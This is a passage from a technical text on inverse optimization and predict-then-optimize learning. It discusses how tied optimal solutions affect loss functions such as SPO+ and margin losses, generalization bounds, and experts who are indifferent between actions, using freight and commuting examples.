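The two columns differ only for a target basis with adjustable right-hand sides. In the program with y, s and t, the optimal solution is unique for every p, so the ties are between descriptions of the same decision. Someone who only wants to predict the decision can ignore these ties. When the feasible actions are known and only the objective is uncertain, as in the earlier sections, checking that a complete decision is the unique optimum is tractable, as is checking that it is optimal.

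The pessimistic question can also be harder to answer. Suppose we can learn about the target set only by asking whether particular points belong to it. One optimal solution in the target set is enough for an optimistic yes, but a pessimistic yes requires every optimal solution to be in the set. If the optimal solutions fill an n-dimensional cube, the target set might be missing any one of the 2ⁿ corners, and each query can rule out only one of these possibilities.

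### Losses based on the best or the worst optimal action

The loss functions used to fit an objective also take one of these two views. The two most common, the distance to the nearest optimal solution and the suboptimality loss, are optimistic because both are zero whenever the observed decision is one of several tied optimal solutions. *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* (Aswani, Shen and Siddiq, 2015) uses the squared distance, averaged over the observations. *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, 2015) shows that a third loss, based on first-order optimality conditions, is also optimistic when the objective is convex and differentiable.

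Aswani and colleagues prefer the distance because it leads to *consistent* estimates, whose predictions become as accurate as the model allows as the data grow. But they measure accuracy by the same distance to the nearest optimal solution, so a consistent estimate can still end up at a tie. They also prove that minimising the loss is NP-hard. The problem in their proof always has a single optimal solution, so ties are not what makes it hard.

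Elmachtoub and Grigas take the pessimistic view. In their setting the true costs become known afterwards, and the aim is to predict them from information available beforehand. For predicted costs ĉ and true costs c, their *unambiguous* loss is

max over w in Opt(ĉ) of ⟨c, w⟩ − min over all feasible w of ⟨c, w⟩,

the regret from the worst decision that is optimal under the prediction. They also consider taking the best such decision and reject it, because a model could then always predict costs of zero. Every decision would tie, including the right one, and the loss would always be zero. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) uses the unambiguous loss for the same reason.

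Because the unambiguous loss is hard to minimise, Elmachtoub and Grigas replace it with a convex upper bound called SPO+. The freight problem shows how these losses change around a tie. Suppose the true costs are 6 by road and 5 by rail, so the firm uses rail, and an observer knows the cost of rail but has to estimate the cost of road.

| Estimated road cost | Squared distance to nearest optimum | Suboptimality loss | Worst-case regret | SPO+ |
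|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4.99 | 2 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At an estimate of 5, all splits tie. The two optimistic losses are already zero, but the worst-case regret is still 1 because the firm would lose that much by sending everything by road. SPO+ stays positive beyond the tie and reaches zero only when the estimated advantage of rail is half the true one. Minimising SPO+ therefore creates a margin in this example, as the incenter's constraint does.

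Elmachtoub and Grigas don't consider the choice of tie-breaking rule a major practical issue, because they expect predicted costs to have a unique optimum. That expectation is reasonable for predictions that vary continuously, but less so when the same contexts recur and the estimator stops at the edge of a consistency set.

An observer in inverse optimization can't compute the worst-case regret, because the observer never learns the expert's costs. The observer could instead use the largest distance from the observed decision to any optimal solution of the estimate. In the freight example, the square of this distance would be 2 at the tie, the same as for an estimate that is clearly too low.

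### A margin around predictions with several optima

The jump in the worst-case regret also makes it harder to prove that a model will do well on new data. Many proofs need a loss that is *Lipschitz*, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the prediction. *Generalization Bounds in the Predict-then-Optimize Framework* (El Balghiti, Elmachtoub and colleagues, 2019) obtains such a loss by treating predictions close to a tie as partly wrong.

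They start with feasible regions that curve everywhere, such as a disc. On these, only a prediction of zero produces ties, so the length ‖ĉ‖ is the distance from a tie. For a chosen width γ, the *margin loss* is

- the regret, if ‖ĉ‖ > γ
- (‖ĉ‖/γ) × regret + (1 − ‖ĉ‖/γ) × ω(c), if ‖ĉ‖ ≤ γ.

Here ω(c) is the largest possible regret under the true costs, which is the difference in cost between the worst and best feasible decisions. For example, a prediction that points in the same direction as the true costs but has length γ/2 has zero regret, yet its margin loss is ω(c)/2.

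The margin loss is never below the regret. It is Lipschitz because, when the costs are away from zero, a small change in them moves the best point of a curved region only slightly. The Lipschitz constant is 5‖c‖/(γμ), where μ measures the curvature of the region.

With probability at least 1 − β over T observations, every model in the chosen class then satisfies

expected regret ≤ average margin loss on the data + K/(γμ) + ω √( log(1/β) / (2T) ),

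where ω is now the largest regret under any possible costs. K depends on the size of the costs and the flexibility of the class, and for linear models with bounded coefficients it shrinks like 1/√T. A wider margin reduces the second term but counts more predictions as close to a tie.

The 2019 version leaves polyhedra as an open problem for this method. Polyhedra are harder because ties occur on every boundary between the cones of different corners. In the journal version, El Balghiti and colleagues extend the method to bounded polyhedra with a known list of corners. They again place the margin around predictions without a unique optimum.

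*Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* (Zhang, Amin and Perakis, 2026) gives a formula for the distance to the nearest tie when no corner is degenerate. The formula divides the reduced cost of each variable that equals zero by the length of the edge direction along which that variable would increase, then takes the smallest result. In the freight problem, with road estimated at 5.2, the reduced cost is 0.2 and the edge direction (1, −1) has length √2, so the distance is about 0.14. If this distance replaces ‖ĉ‖ and γ = 0.1, the margin loss is zero at 5.2 and about 0.93 at 5.01, even though the prediction of 5.01 leads to the right decision.

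Zhang and colleagues also write that regret is zero whenever the predicted and true costs lie in the same cone, but this can fail on the cone's boundary. If the predicted costs are (5, 5) and the true costs are (6, 5), both lie in the cone for rail, but a solver that breaks the tie in favour of road has a regret of 1.

El Balghiti and colleagues also prove a bound for polyhedra that needs no margin. For a linear model with m coefficients and a region with N corners, the expected regret exceeds the average regret on the data by at most

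2ω √( 2m log(TN²) / T ) + ω √( log(1/β) / (2T) ).

With ten coefficients, 100 corners, 10,000 observations and β = 0.05, that is about 40% of the largest possible regret. Ties need no separate treatment here because the solver is fixed and the average counts the regret of the decisions it returns. If the solver breaks a tie badly on the data, the average includes the resulting regret, which an optimistic loss would not count.

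All these bounds shrink like 1/√T, more slowly than the d/T of the scenario bounds. Fatemi and colleagues point out that their result is stronger even though El Balghiti and colleagues assume access to more data, namely the costs. But the scenario bounds require an expert who never makes a mistake, while El Balghiti and colleagues allow costs that vary randomly even in the same context.

### Experts who are indifferent

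So far the expert has had one best action in every context. In a footnote to their paper, Fatemi and colleagues say that their generalization bounds also apply without this assumption, in the form

P( Opt(s, θ*) ∩ Opt(s, θ̂) = ∅ ).

An error then occurs only when the two optimal sets share no action. This is the optimistic requirement again, with the expert's whole optimal set as the target.

For the commuting driver, with w = 3, suppose that on foggy mornings the motorway takes 30 minutes, the bridge 36 and the back road 42. With tolls included, the values are 45, 42 and 42. The driver is indifferent between the bridge and the back road and tosses a coin. The estimate's optimal set can relate to the driver's in five ways:

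| Estimate | Optimal set of the estimate | Relation to the driver's set | Regret if ties go to the faster route | Regret if ties go to the cheaper route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 3 | Bridge, back road | Equal | 0 | 0 |
| w = 3.1 | Back road | Inside it | 0 | 0 |
| w = 2 | Motorway, bridge | Partly overlapping | 3 | 0 |
| θ = 0 | All three | Contains it | 3 | 0 |
| w = 1 | Motorway | Disjoint | 3 | 3 |

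Under the footnote's criterion, only the last row is an error, although the estimates w = 2 and θ = 0 can lead to just as much regret. To guarantee zero regret under every tie-breaking rule, the estimate's optimal set must lie inside the expert's, which is the pessimistic requirement with the same target.

The footnote's criterion is also weaker than it needs to be. If the coin tosses are independent from one morning to the next, each context-choice pair is an independent draw, and the driver's own weight satisfies all the resulting constraints. The proof of Proposition 2.1 then bounds the probability that the driver's next choice lies outside the estimate's optimal set. This guarantee is stronger because the choice always lies outside that set when the driver's and the estimate's optimal sets are disjoint.

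When a decision-maker is indifferent between actions, the observed choices can identify the objective exactly but make a margin impossible. Suppose the observer sees the driver take the bridge on one foggy morning and the back road on another. The first choice requires w ≤ 3 and the second requires w ≥ 3. Only w = 3 satisfies both, so the consistency set has no interior and the incenter program has no solution.

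Action-level error is a poor measure for such an expert. Even an observer who knows that w is 3 will mispredict the route on half of the foggy mornings, and these errors leave the driver no worse off. Regret is a fairer measure for an observer who chooses on the driver's behalf, because it is positive only when the chosen route is worse by the driver's own objective. But a traffic planner who wants to know how many cars will cross the bridge needs more than an estimate with no regret. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues note that when an agent has several optimal responses, their distribution depends on the algorithm the agent uses to choose. This driver's algorithm is a coin toss, and the planner would have to estimate its odds separately from the objective.
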